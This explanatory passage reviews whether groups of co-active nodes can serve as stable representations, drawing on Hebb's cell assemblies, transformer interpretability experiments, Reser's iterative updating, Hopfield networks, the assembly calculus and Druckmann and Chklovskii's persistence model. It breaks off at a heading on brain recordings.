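# Whether groups of co-active nodes can serve as stable representations in neural networks

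## Nodes, ensembles and successive states

An artificial neural network, such as one that runs a chatbot or an image recogniser, is a computer program made of many small computing elements, called nodes, units or artificial neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the connections between nodes, but nobody assigns the nodes meanings, so researchers have to infer from the numbers inside a trained network how it represents a dog or a past tense. One long-standing proposal is to look for groups of nodes that become active together. If the proposal is right, the same group should become active again when the same thing reappears, and it should affect what the network computes. It should also stay active, or at least keep its meaning, as the network steps from one internal state to the next. The idea came from the study of brains, and how far it holds in artificial networks depends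 largely on what is meant by a group, a representation and a step.

### Local and distributed representation

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a node as a weighted sum followed by an activation function. The node multiplies each input by the weight of its connection and adds the results, and the function turns that sum into the node's output, called its activation. A common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With this function, a node with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the inputs 4 and 1 has a sum of 1 and an activation of 1. If the inputs are 4 and 3, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. In many networks few activations are exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold above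 which a node counts as active, and the list of active nodes depends on that choice.

The simplest way to represent things with nodes is to give each thing its own node, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many nodes, and each node helps represent many things. This increases capacity, since ten nodes used locally can represent only ten things, but there are 210 patterns in which exactly four of the ten are active.

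Besides saving nodes, sharing them lets a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the active nodes. If gorillas have a similar pattern over the same nodes, the change also applies to gorillas without further training. However, sharing nodes makes it hard to represent two things at once. If nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for a dog and nodes 3, 4, 5 and 6 stand for a cat, then nodes 1 to 6 are all active when both are present. That set also contains nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6, which may stand for something else. Hinton and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty with chimpanzees and onions by using separate groups of nodes for the one who likes and the thing liked.

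A pattern in this sense gives a value for every node, including the silent ones. The book chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* (2003) describes a pattern more loosely, as a set of simultaneously activated nodes, each of which can help encode several inputs. This is closer to an ensemble, which is a group of nodes that is repeatedly active together and is proposed to represent one thing.

### Hebb's cell assembly

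The ensemble idea goes back to Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University, started by asking why some people kept high intelligence scores after losing large parts of the brain; one woman scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex. He also wanted to explain attention and expectation, where behaviour depends on more than the current stimulus. To explain both, he needed a brain process that didn't depend on any particular cell and could run for a while by itself.

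Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a scattered group of cells "capable of acting briefly as a closed system". An assembly forms slowly, through frequent repetition of a sight that fires roughly the same cells each time. When one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the contact between them grows, and the second cell follows the first more reliably. Eventually some of these strengthened links close into loops, so that activity can return to where it began. Activity in a single ring of cells would soon stop, because cells need time to recover after firing. By the estimate Hebb cites, it could hardly last a hundredth of a second in a short closed circuit. Hebb therefore pictured an irregular three-dimensional lattice with many alternative routes, in which activity might continue for half a second or a second. He chose this duration, without measuring it, to match how long a single content of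 perception seems to last.

The alternative routes make an assembly resistant to damage. Suppose it needs *n* parallel pathways at some point and has *n* + 4. It still works with up to four unavailable. With five unavailable it fails, though it may work again half a second later.

Two features of Hebb's original theory complicate any claim that assemblies are stable. An assembly's membership changes as it develops, because some cells fall out of step and drop out while others join. One cell can also belong to different assemblies at different times, depending on the activity of the cells around it. Hebb had the idea that different inputs share much of their activity even earlier. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) traces it to a paper he wrote for a neurology class in 1934. Hebb also proposed that one assembly helps to arouse the next, and he called the resulting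 chain a phase sequence.

Later neuroscientists kept Hebb's terms but did not always mean the same thing by them. As *Controlling neuronal assemblies* describes Hebb's theory, strengthened connections allow activity in a few members to "ignite" the whole group, which is a strong causal claim. Yuste and Cossart, in *Neuronal ensembles*, define an ensemble by recurring patterns of coordinated activity, which is a claim about correlation. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* points out that researchers often lump together neurons from one brain area without even checking whether they act in coordination. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* reports groups of neurons that fired in synchrony but avoids calling them cell assemblies, because the study had not tied the groups to behaviour or recorded the cells that might receive their signals.

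### When a group represents something

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it must take away or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. For an ensemble, the first condition involves two correlations, one among the nodes and one between the group and the concept it supposedly represents. The second concerns the group's effect on the network's predictions.

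Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, divides the matter more finely. An internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman holds that the four conditions are enough together and leaves open whether all are necessary. Information here is mutual information, which for a state *R* and a feature *z* is

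I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) measures how unpredictable *R* is and H(R | z) how unpredictable it remains once *z* is known. If a group is active on half of all inputs, and exactly on those that show a dog, then H(R) is one bit, H(R | z) is zero, and the group carries one full bit about dogs. But information is cheap. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, in Yetman's example, and nobody would say that the map represents the ink when all anyone does with it is navigate.

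Nodes can be active together for trivial reasons, such as all responding to brightness or to the start of a sentence. A group that is active when dogs appear may be responding to grass, if the training photographs show dogs on lawns. Even if the group does respond to dogs, later parts of the network may not use it.

The usual way to test whether a network depends on a group of nodes is ablation, which sets their activations to zero or to their average. Freiesleben reviews work by David Bau and colleagues, who matched parts of image classifiers to concepts by comparing where a part was most active with where people had marked the concept. In one network they could link up to 37 units to "airplane". In follow-up experiments, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane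 units would probably do little. That is an inference from averages, though, and the group could matter more than its members seem to, because if several nodes do the same job, losing any one of them may have little effect.

Other experiments show the same gap with better controls. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that repeatedly updates its hidden state while solving sudokus and mazes. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, recovered many facts about the puzzles. Removing what the probes had found affected the answers only weakly, or no more than random removals did. Probes can also miss information that affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in images, swapping some middle-layer states changed the answer, although probes could read little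 about the count from them. Probes could read the count clearly from the final-layer states of the same objects, but those states no longer affected the answer.

A deeper difficulty for ensembles is that, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the things that carry content in a trained network are generally neither single neurons nor sets of neurons, and can be identified only after a translation such as a rotation of the activations. For example, suppose the sum of two nodes' activations represents how dog-like an image is, and the first minus the second represents how large the animal is. Activations of 3 and 1 then mean a dog-likeness of 4 and a size of 2, while activations of 1 and 3 mean the same dog-likeness and a size of −2. Both nodes are active in both cases, so the list of active nodes is the same for a large dog and a small one.

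In this example, a direction represents the pattern. A direction is a fixed set of weights over nodes, and the weighted sum of the nodes' activations measures how strongly the pattern is present. An ensemble is the special case in which all members have equal weight and all other nodes have none. Researchers call a direction a feature when a method such as a sparse autoencoder identifies it as a candidate representation. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct activations from a few active items out of many. Much of the evidence on artificial networks concerns features, and it applies to ensembles only to the extent that a feature's weight is concentrated on an identifiable group of nodes.

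### Steps inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately.

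In attention, each position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Better matches get higher weights, and the network adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Since the keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, the program stores them instead of recomputing them. The MLP neurons are the closest equivalent in a transformer to the node described above. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies an activation function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the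 network again at the new position.

A network can therefore go from one state to the next in three quite different ways.

| Processing step | Are the same nodes used again? | What links the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Next layer | No, each layer has its own MLP neurons | The residual stream at the same position |
| Next token | Yes, the same layers run at the new position | Stored keys and values, and the chosen token |
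| Next loop | Yes, the same layers run again | The internal state that the last pass produced |

Ordinary transformers take the first two kinds of step. Networks that feed their internal state back into the same nodes take the third, and they are the closest to what Hebb had in mind.

These differences limit what one can compare. Neuron 17 in layer 5 and neuron 17 in layer 6 share only an index number, so it makes no sense to ask whether "the same neuron" stays active from layer to layer. All layers share the residual stream, however, so one can ask whether the same direction is present in it at different layers. One can also ask whether the same neuron is active at two successive tokens, but the network computes its activation separately for each token, from different inputs, so the neuron does not stay on in between.

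### Two kinds of overlap

"Overlapping ensembles" can mean two things. In membership overlap, two different ensembles share some nodes, whether or not they are ever active one after the other. In state overlap, two successive states share some active nodes or features. Jared Reser's proposal is about state overlap, with part of the active set carrying over while the rest is replaced.

The usual measure of overlap between sets is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. If nodes {1, 2, 3, 4} are active in one state and {3, 4, 5, 6} in the next, the states share 2 of 6 nodes and the similarity is 0.33. Perhaps {3, 4} is an ensemble that persisted while {1, 2} gave way to {5, 6}. Or {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} may be two ensembles with shared members, in which case one replaced the other and neither persisted. The similarity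 is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing from other inputs which nodes belong together.

An overlap also needs a baseline. Two random sets of 50 nodes out of 1,000 share 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 nodes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so ten shared nodes would be far more than expected by chance. But this assumes that all nodes are equally likely to be active. Suppose 30 nodes are active on every input and only the other 20 active nodes vary. Any two states then share about 30 nodes, a Jaccard similarity of 0.44, even if their content is unrelated. A fair baseline keeps each node's rate of activity and pairs the inputs at random.

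For graded activity, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator multiplies the two states node by node and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their overall size. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with no active nodes in common score 0. Over three nodes, the states (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) have the same active set, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, but their cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. One large activation that both states share can dominate the cosine score. The states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) score 0.99 for this reason, even if the interesting content is all in the other two nodes. Subtracting the average state first removes much of this effect.

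### Three ways for information to last

Information can persist after the activity that first carried it has ended. For example, a user might tell a chatbot at the start of a conversation that her name is Ana, and the chatbot might use the name correctly 500 tokens later.

One possibility is that a group of nodes stays active and represents the name throughout. Hebb's reverberating assembly works this way, and a looped network could too. A transformer can only imitate this, by recomputing the same activity at every token.

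Another option is to store information outside activity and recompute it when needed. Hinton and colleagues describe the long-term form, in which inactive patterns "do not exist anywhere" as patterns, but the connection strengths allow the network to re-create them. In a transformer, the stored keys and values do something similar for the length of one text. The nodes that responded to "Ana" can be inactive for 499 tokens, and attention can still retrieve information computed from their activity.

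Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found this in two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. Blocking attention from the closing position to that opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. They also ran the network on corrupted input and copied in activations from a clean run at the closing position. This restored performance fully when the activations came from after the second layer's attention, but not at all when they came from before it. So the second layer's attention brought the identity of the opening bracket to the closing position, where it had not been available earlier. The models are tiny and a single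 look-up solves the task, which favours this mechanism.

The remaining possibility is that the network reads its own output. If the chatbot has written "Ana wants a refund" earlier in its reply, the name is in the text, and the network can use it when producing every later token. This route passes very little information, since each step reduces thousands of internal numbers to the choice of one token.

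Detecting the name with a probe at token 5 and again at token 505 does not distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to silence the nodes in between, block attention to the early positions or change the written text, and then check whether the name is lost.

### Tests of a unit

To count as a stable unit, an ensemble should recur, meaning that the same nodes, or nearly the same, are active together on separate occasions more often than their individual rates predict. Removing it should also have a larger effect than removing a random group of equal size. The comparison is needed because any damage can upset a network. In one surprising case, Sharma and colleagues found almost no effect when they removed the directions from which a probe could read the distance between brackets, but substantial harm when they removed the same number of random directions. Other interventions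 in the same study suggested that the probe's directions help to steer attention, so calling them unused would be too strong.

The group should also be sufficient for its effect, so that activating it when it would normally be silent produces the behaviour. A group can pass this test even if removing it changes nothing, because another group may do the same job. Next, the group should persist over several processing steps, for longer than the similarity of successive inputs would explain.

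Finally, a group's meaning should stay the same, which persistence does not guarantee. A group can stay active while the rest of the network comes to use it differently, and in Hebb's theory an assembly can go on serving one perception while its members change. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a component can pass several other tests and still fail this one. The study tested attention heads rather than groups of nodes, but the same logic applies. In a language model called Qwen, silencing five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than it damaged other tasks, and restoring the leading head's normal activity at the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage caused by removing it. Information about the task was also readable from the selected heads. Quirke then copied the leading head's activity from an addition prompt into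 a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but in the control, activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The copied activity had therefore carried over something about the general context, not the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full version of this test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer, which leaves open whether other components would pass.

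## Theoretical models of stable and overlapping ensembles

In a mathematical model of a network, the theorist sets the wiring and the learning rule, then can work out which groups of nodes form and how long they last. Such a model can show that a kind of persistence is possible, or that one property does not follow from another, but not that a brain or a language model works the same way.

### Reser's iterative updating

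Jared Reser's proposal concerns working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps in mind while using it. The proposal appeared in a 2016 opinion article, *Incremental change in the set of coactive cortical assemblies enables mental continuity*, and *A Cognitive Architecture for Machine Consciousness and Artificial Superintelligence* (Reser, 2022) develops it at length. Reser assumes that updates to working memory are usually partial, whereas psychologists often treat them as replacing all the old contents. In the basic diagram, nodes b, c, d and e are active at one moment. At the next, b has stopped, f has started, and c, d and e have stayed active. The two states share three of five distinct nodes, a Jaccard similarity of 0.6.

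In a parallel diagram, the letters stand for whole ideas, or items, and each item corresponds to an ensemble spread over several areas of the cortex. In Reser's example, someone thinks of brownies (B), a friend called Cameron (C), shopping (D) and a grocery store (E). Together these remind the person that Cameron likes milk with brownies, so milk (F) replaces brownies, while Cameron, shopping and the store remain. Reser suggests that the neurons that stay active longest correspond to the topic of thought, while the details change.

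Reser calls the process that selects the next item "multiassociative search". Every active item sends activation to the items associated with it, and the contributions add up. Items that receive enough activation stay in the active set or join it, and active items that receive too little drop out. For example, "red", "truck", "siren" and "fire" are each linked to many other ideas, but when all four are active, their combined activation may be greatest at "firefighters". The whole active set jointly activates the next item, whereas in Hebb's phase sequence one assembly helps to arouse the next.

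Reser describes the search rule as a function from the current contents of working memory to the next item, but also holds that the same four items can lead to different responses if they arrived in a different order. The rule is incomplete because a list of active items does not record their order. Something else would have to record it, such as differences in how active the items are, or the temporary changes in connection strength that Reser assigns to a second, slower store.

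Some neurons keep firing for seconds after a stimulus ends, and for different lengths of time. Reser argues that successive sets of active neurons must overlap because these neurons neither start nor stop together. But successive states overlap in any system whose nodes stay active for a while, if it is observed often enough. In one of Reser's hypothetical recordings, each neuron fires for four seconds and five new ones start every second, so 20 are active at any moment. States one second apart share 15 neurons, and states four seconds apart share none. The amount of overlap depends on how long neurons fire compared with the interval between observations, not on whether they represent anything.

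Reser's more interesting claims are hypotheses: that the longest-active neurons represent the topic, that pooled activation determines the next item, and that thought depends on both. Reser supports the second with priming experiments, in which reading "water" speeds up the recognition of "splash". These show that activation spreads from one word, but not that four items jointly activate the next. Reser also lists open questions for experimenters, including whether the activity behind working memory constantly undergoes partial changes, and whether single neurons or whole items enter and leave. Reser describes an ensemble as a "fuzzy set" of cells that varies each time the concept becomes active.

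*An Artificial Intelligence that Simulates Human Working Memory* (Reser, 2022) claims that no machine combines partial updating with this kind of search. Transformers are an obvious test of this claim. When a language model that has processed 1,000 tokens adds one more, its store of keys and values grows from 1,000 positions to 1,001, and attention can draw on all of them for the next token. The stored context therefore changes only slightly at each step, and many stored items together influence the next token.

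Reser concedes much of this in the longer article, which describes the context window (the text a model can take into account) as updating incrementally, and its tokens as combining their activation to find the next word. This leaves the narrower claim that the overlap in a transformer is in stored vectors, not in neurons that stay active. A transformer also has no small store from which an item drops out for lack of support, since attention can retrieve any token still in the window.

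Reser adds that language models have words as inputs and outputs but no internal representations of them. This claim is hard to reconcile with the bracket-matching transformers that Sharma and colleagues studied, in which an internal state encoded the identity of an opening bracket and determined the answer. The evidence so far suggests that transformers have versions of partial updating and joint search but lack the sustained activity that Reser's account of the brain depends on.

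### Attractors in a Hopfield network

Reser expects long chains of updates to converge on certain stable sets of items, and calls these attractor states. An attractor is a state to which a recurrent network returns after a small disturbance. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes the standard example, a network that recovers a whole memory from a large enough part of it.

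Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, give the mathematics. The network has N nodes, and every node has a connection to every other. A node's value is +1 when it fires and −1 when it is silent. To store P patterns, the designer sets the weight between nodes i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_μi ξ_μj,

where ξ_μi is the value of node i in pattern μ. Nodes that have the same value in most patterns get a positive weight, and nodes that mostly differ get a negative one. The network then picks one node at a time at random and applies the update rule

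x_i(t+1) = sign(Σ_{j≠i} J_ij x_j(t)).

A node fires (+1) if the weighted sum of the other nodes' values is positive and falls silent (−1) if the sum is negative. Suppose four nodes store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and a disturbance flips the fourth node to +1. Each of the other three contributes −1/4 to the fourth node's sum. The total is −3/4, so the node returns to −1.

Hopfield also found a quantity, the energy, that never rises during this process:

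E = −½ Σ_ij x_i J_ij x_j.

The network's energy when node k fires, minus its energy when k is silent, is −2 Σ_{j≠k} J_kj x_j. If the sum is positive, firing gives the lower energy, and the update rule makes the node fire. If the sum is negative, silence gives the lower energy, and the rule makes the node silent. Each change therefore lowers the energy, and since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually settle in one whose energy no single flip can lower. This argument requires symmetric weights, J_ij = J_ji, and updating one node at a time.

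The energy has a second form that shows where the network settles. The overlap of the current state with pattern μ is

m_μ = (1/N) Σ_j ξ_μj x_j,

which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated state. The energy is then E = −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ², so states that closely match a stored pattern have low energy. In the four-node example, the disturbed state has an overlap of 0.5 and an energy of −0.5, and the restored state has an overlap of 1 and an energy of −2.

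With many patterns, each one interferes with the others. When the state equals pattern ν, the sum that reaches node i is approximately

ξ_νi + (1/N) Σ_{μ≠ν} ξ_μi Σ_j ξ_μj ξ_νj.

The first term is the correct value, +1 or −1, and the rest is interference. If the patterns are random, the interference has a typical size of √(P/N). With 1,000 nodes and 50 patterns this is 0.22, and the interference almost never reaches the size of 1 needed to flip a node. With 138 patterns it is 0.37, and about four nodes in 1,000 flip at the first update. These errors then increase the interference at other nodes. Physicists who analysed very large networks found that recall breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per node. Below that load the state settles close to the stored pattern, with a few errors, but above it the errors multiply until the state barely resembles the pattern.

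Even random patterns share many active nodes. Each pattern activates about half the nodes, so about a quarter of all nodes are active in both of any two patterns, giving a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. This sharing does no systematic harm because the two patterns agree on about as many nodes as they disagree on, so their overlap *m* is close to 0. Sharing becomes a problem when two patterns agree on more nodes than expected by chance.

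Suppose three other patterns each have an overlap of 0.4 with the one the network is recalling, meaning that each agrees with it on 70 per cent of the nodes. At a node where all three disagree with it, they contribute −1.2 against the correct +1, and the node flips. The network then moves towards what the patterns have in common. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe Kanter and Sompolinsky's remedy, the projection method, which uses the overlaps between patterns to correct the weights. If two patterns have an overlap of 0.8 and the network is in the first, the ordinary measure gives an overlap of 1 with the first and 0.8 with the second. The corrected measure gives 1 and 0, so the second pattern no longer interferes. However, each weight now depends on the overlaps among all the patterns, whereas Hopfield's weights depend only on the two nodes they connect.

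Failed recall can look like partial success when patterns are alike. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) concerns networks that link each pattern to a different one. When the researchers overloaded such a network with unrelated patterns, the overlap between its state and the correct pattern fell towards zero. With related patterns, it levelled off at about 0.30, the typical overlap between any two of the patterns. The network had kept the patterns' common structure but lost the individual memory. In some settings many of the patterns had become identical, which raised the average overlap and made recall look stable.

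Overlap between memories can, however, increase a network's capacity. In *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025) studied models with a learning rule inferred from neurobiological data. In classic models, overlaps with other memories make the input to each neuron noisier without changing its average. Under the inferred rule, overlaps also lowered the average input, so fewer neurons were active and the network could store more memories.

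Hopfield networks also have stable states other than the patterns they store. Some are mirror images of stored patterns, with every node reversed. These have the same energy as the originals because energy depends on the square of the overlap. Others are mixtures, in which each node takes the value it has in most of, say, three stored patterns. For random patterns, such a mixture has an overlap of about 0.5 with each of the three. A group of nodes can thus be active together and resist disturbance without representing any single pattern that the network learned.

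The stability of a Hopfield network also conflicts with Reser's partial updating. Suppose {b, c, d, e} is a stored pattern and {c, d, e, f} is not. If f replaces b, the update rule will tend to restore b and silence f, just as it would correct any other small error. For Reser's scheme to work, each item would need its own attractor, so that individual items were stable but the set could change. Something would also have to end each item's activity eventually.

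There is a closer link to transformers. In what Yampolskaya and Mehta call the modern Hopfield network, nodes can take any value, and the update is a weighted average of the stored patterns:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_μ ξ_μi exp(βm_μ) / Σ_ν exp(βm_ν).

Here *m* is the corrected overlap, and a large β puts nearly all the weight on the best match. This raises the number of patterns the network can store from linear in N to exponential in N. Attention does a very similar calculation with its queries, keys and values. But a Hopfield network applies the same update until its state stops changing, while an ordinary transformer passes the result to the next layer, which has different weights. The similar formulas are therefore no reason to expect a transformer's state to settle into an attractor. Settling is more plausible in trained networks that loop.

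### Assemblies from random wiring

In *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons*, Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues (2020) ask how stable groups of neurons could form in a randomly wired network, whereas the designer of a Hopfield network writes the patterns into its weights. Their model, the assembly calculus, divides a simulated brain into areas of n neurons. Within an area, any neuron connects to any other with the same small probability p, and neurons in certain pairs of areas connect to each other in the same way.

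Time runs in discrete steps. At each step, every neuron adds up the weights of its connections from neurons that fired at the previous step, and the k neurons with the largest sums in each area fire. This cap is a simple substitute for inhibition, the process by which some neurons keep others from firing. Under a form of Hebb's learning rule, when a neuron fires and a neuron it connects to fires at the next step, the weight of that connection grows by a factor of 1 + β. A slower process rescales the weights so that they don't grow without limit. In a typical simulation, n is 10 million, k is 10,000, p is 0.001 and β is 0.1.

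The basic operation, projection, creates an assembly. Suppose a group x of 10,000 neurons fires repeatedly in area A, which has connections to area B. A neuron in B receives ten connections from x on average, but by chance some receive about twice as many. The 10,000 neurons in B with the most input fire, forming a set y₁. At the next step, B receives input from both x and y₁, and the 10,000 neurons with the most input form a new set, y₂, which shares about half its members with y₁. Learning strengthens the connections into neurons that have already fired, which makes them more likely to fire again at later steps. After about ten steps in typical simulations, a stable assembly y has formed, which then fires whenever x does. Its members also have more connections among themselves than random wiring would give, as Hebb had supposed.

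In this model, an assembly can be stable even if its set of active neurons keeps changing. The process has converged once every neuron that fires has already fired earlier in the process, but old members may still drop out and return. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore suggest defining an assembly as a probability distribution over neurons, in which the number of neurons that ever take part is not much larger than k. They also conjecture that the brain can form and modify assemblies about four times a second, the rate at which people produce syllables, whereas assemblies are usually seen as fairly lasting representations.

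Papadimitriou and Vempala (2019), in *Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons*, proved limits on how many neurons take part. If β is at least a certain threshold β₀, the total is, with high probability, at most

k / (1 − exp(−(β/β₀)²)).

This is 1.58k at the threshold and 1.02k at twice the threshold, so an assembly under strong learning is hardly larger than a single active set. But for the typical values above, their formula gives a β₀ of about 0.43, more than four times the β of 0.1 in the simulations. Their bound for weaker learning, k(n/k)^{1/(4β)}, is larger than the number of neurons in the whole area at the same values. Papadimitriou and Vempala acknowledge that this guarantee is meaningful only if k is large enough relative to n. At brain-like settings, the evidence for compact assemblies therefore comes mainly from simulations.

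They also proved a result about membership overlap. Take two groups of neurons that have a fraction α of their members in common, let each fire once into a new area, and apply the cap. Up to a constant factor, the fraction that the two resulting sets have in common is on average at least

(k/n)^{(1−α)/(1+α)} / (ln(n/k))^{α/(1+α)}.

When a fly smells an odour, about 100 of 2,000 cells stay active. If two odours activate inputs that overlap by half, the formula gives an overlap of about 0.26 among the active cells, compared with 0.05 by chance. For a mammal, with an active fraction (k/n) of 0.001, it gives about 0.05, compared with 0.001 by chance. A single projection therefore reduces the overlap but leaves it far above chance. The guarantee is weaker for assemblies that form by repeated firing and learning. It covers only the core, the neurons that fire at both of the first two steps, and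 the two cores keep at least about a quarter of the overlap from the first step. In simulations, whole assemblies keep much of their overlap.

Another operation, association, increases the overlap between two assemblies in the same area. If the groups that originally produced them fire together for several steps, each assembly takes on some of the other's neurons and loses some of its own. Two random assemblies of 10,000 neurons out of 10 million would share about ten neurons. After association they might share 800 to 1,000, based on human recordings cited by Papadimitriou and colleagues that suggest an overlap of 8 to 10 per cent. In this model, the overlap carries information about which things have occurred together.

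Merging takes two assemblies in different areas and creates a new one in a third area, with strong connections in both directions. It might combine "ship" and "sunk" into a phrase. Because the new assembly sends activity back to the two original assemblies, some of their members also change. The model can also complete partial patterns. In one simulation, Papadimitriou and colleagues activated a random 40 per cent of a well-trained assembly, and nearly the whole assembly fired.

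These results show how an assembly forms and returns while something keeps activating it, but not how long it would stay active afterwards. To turn the model into a programming system, Papadimitriou and colleagues also added operations that read which assembly is active or switch an area on and off, and they acknowledge that these have less biological support than the rest. Later, *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) used the model to learn categories, and *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) applied it to speech. *Beyond Deep Learning* also notes that an earlier sentence parser made from assembly operations used assemblies that its designers had defined beforehand, so the parser is not evidence that assemblies for words would form by themselves.

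### A fixed readout from changing activity

Even in the assembly calculus, where an assembly's active neurons change, they are drawn repeatedly from a limited pool. Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012), in *Neuronal Circuits Underlying Persistent Representations Despite Time Varying Activity*, showed that a representation can stay exactly the same while the activity that encodes it moves to different neurons. They wanted to explain why many prefrontal neurons keep changing their activity while an animal holds one thing in memory.

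They assume that the represented quantity is a weighted sum,

s = Σ_i d_i a_i,

where a_i is the activity of neuron i and d_i is what each unit of that activity contributes. If the quantity has several dimensions, such as a position on a plane, d_i is a vector. The representation stays constant if the changes in activity cancel out:

Σ_i d_i (da_i/dt) = 0.

If no neuron's contribution can be made up from those of the others, this condition holds only when every neuron's activity stays constant. But if there are more neurons than dimensions, their contributions are redundant, and some changes in activity have no effect on the sum. These changes form the null space.

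The simplest case has two nodes and the readout s = a₁ + a₂. At first the activity is (1, 0), so s = 1. Later it is (0, 1), and s is still 1. The two states share no active node, so their Jaccard and cosine similarities are both 0. If node 2 gains activity as fast as node 1 loses it, s stays at 1 throughout the change.

Druckmann and Chklovskii worked out what wiring would produce this compensation automatically. In their model each neuron's activity decays by itself, and input from other neurons adds to it:

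τ da_i/dt = −a_i + Σ_j L_ij a_j,

where τ is the time that a neuron takes to respond and L_ij is the weight from neuron j to neuron i. The readout stays constant for every pattern of activity if

d_i = Σ_j d_j L_ji.

A neuron's outgoing connections therefore restore, through other neurons, whatever its decay removes from the representation. In the two-node case both contributions are 1, so each node's outgoing weights must add up to 1. If node 1 connects to node 2 with a weight of 1, and node 2 connects to itself with a weight of 1, then a₁ falls as exp(−t/τ), a₂ rises as 1 − exp(−t/τ), and their sum stays at 1. After three time constants the activity is about (0.05, 0.95).

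The representation stays stable only if the weights are almost exactly right. If they restore only 99 per cent of what decay removes, it fades with a time constant of 100τ, which is one second in Druckmann and Chklovskii's simulations, where τ is 10 milliseconds. They acknowledge this sensitivity, which other models of persistent activity share. They also show that a Hebbian rule can learn suitable weights when the neurons' contributions are arranged evenly enough. In a small simulated network that represented a point on a plane, activity kept changing for more than 30 time constants while the represented point stayed still.

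This proves that the mechanism is possible but does not show that brains use it. Druckmann and Chklovskii note that the few neurons that do stay constant may carry the memory instead, or that the changing activity may represent something that changes, such as elapsed time. In support of their model, they found that sparsely wired versions of the network shared some statistics with real cortex. For example, two-way connections between neurons were nearly five times as common as expected by chance, compared with about four times in cortical data. However, other models could produce the same statistics.

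The two-node case shows that it is logically possible for a representation to persist without state overlap. The representation is a direction with a weight of 1 on each node, and this direction stays fixed. The group {1, 2} can also be said to persist, since at least one member is active at every moment, if a group is defined as a pool of nodes with a fixed readout, much like an assembly whose members are active at different times. But a researcher looking for nodes that are active together would not find this group by comparing the first and last states, because neither contains both nodes.

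The same freedom exists in any network with more than one node, as long as only one readout has to stay constant. Keeping many readouts constant is harder, because each adds a condition that the changes in activity must meet. If a network used superposition to store more features than it has nodes, any change in activity might alter at least one of them.

State overlap is not sufficient for persistence either. In Reser's shopping example, suppose one readout, a_b − a_f, represents what Cameron is buying, and another, a_c + a_d + a_e, represents the topic. When f replaces b, the first readout goes from 1 to −1 and the second stays at 3. The purchase changes and the topic persists, although both are read from the same two states, which have a Jaccard similarity of 0.6. We cannot tell from the overlap alone which one persists, because that depends on how the rest of the network uses each node.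 Even complete overlap would not be enough, because the same nodes can represent a large dog at some activity levels and a small dog at others.

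## Recordings and stimulation of neurons in brains

In Druckmann and Chklovskii's model, a memory can outlast the activity of any particular neuron. An older question is whether memories in real brains depend on continuous firing at all. Most of the evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, in monkeys that have to remember something for a few seconds.

### Firing through the delay

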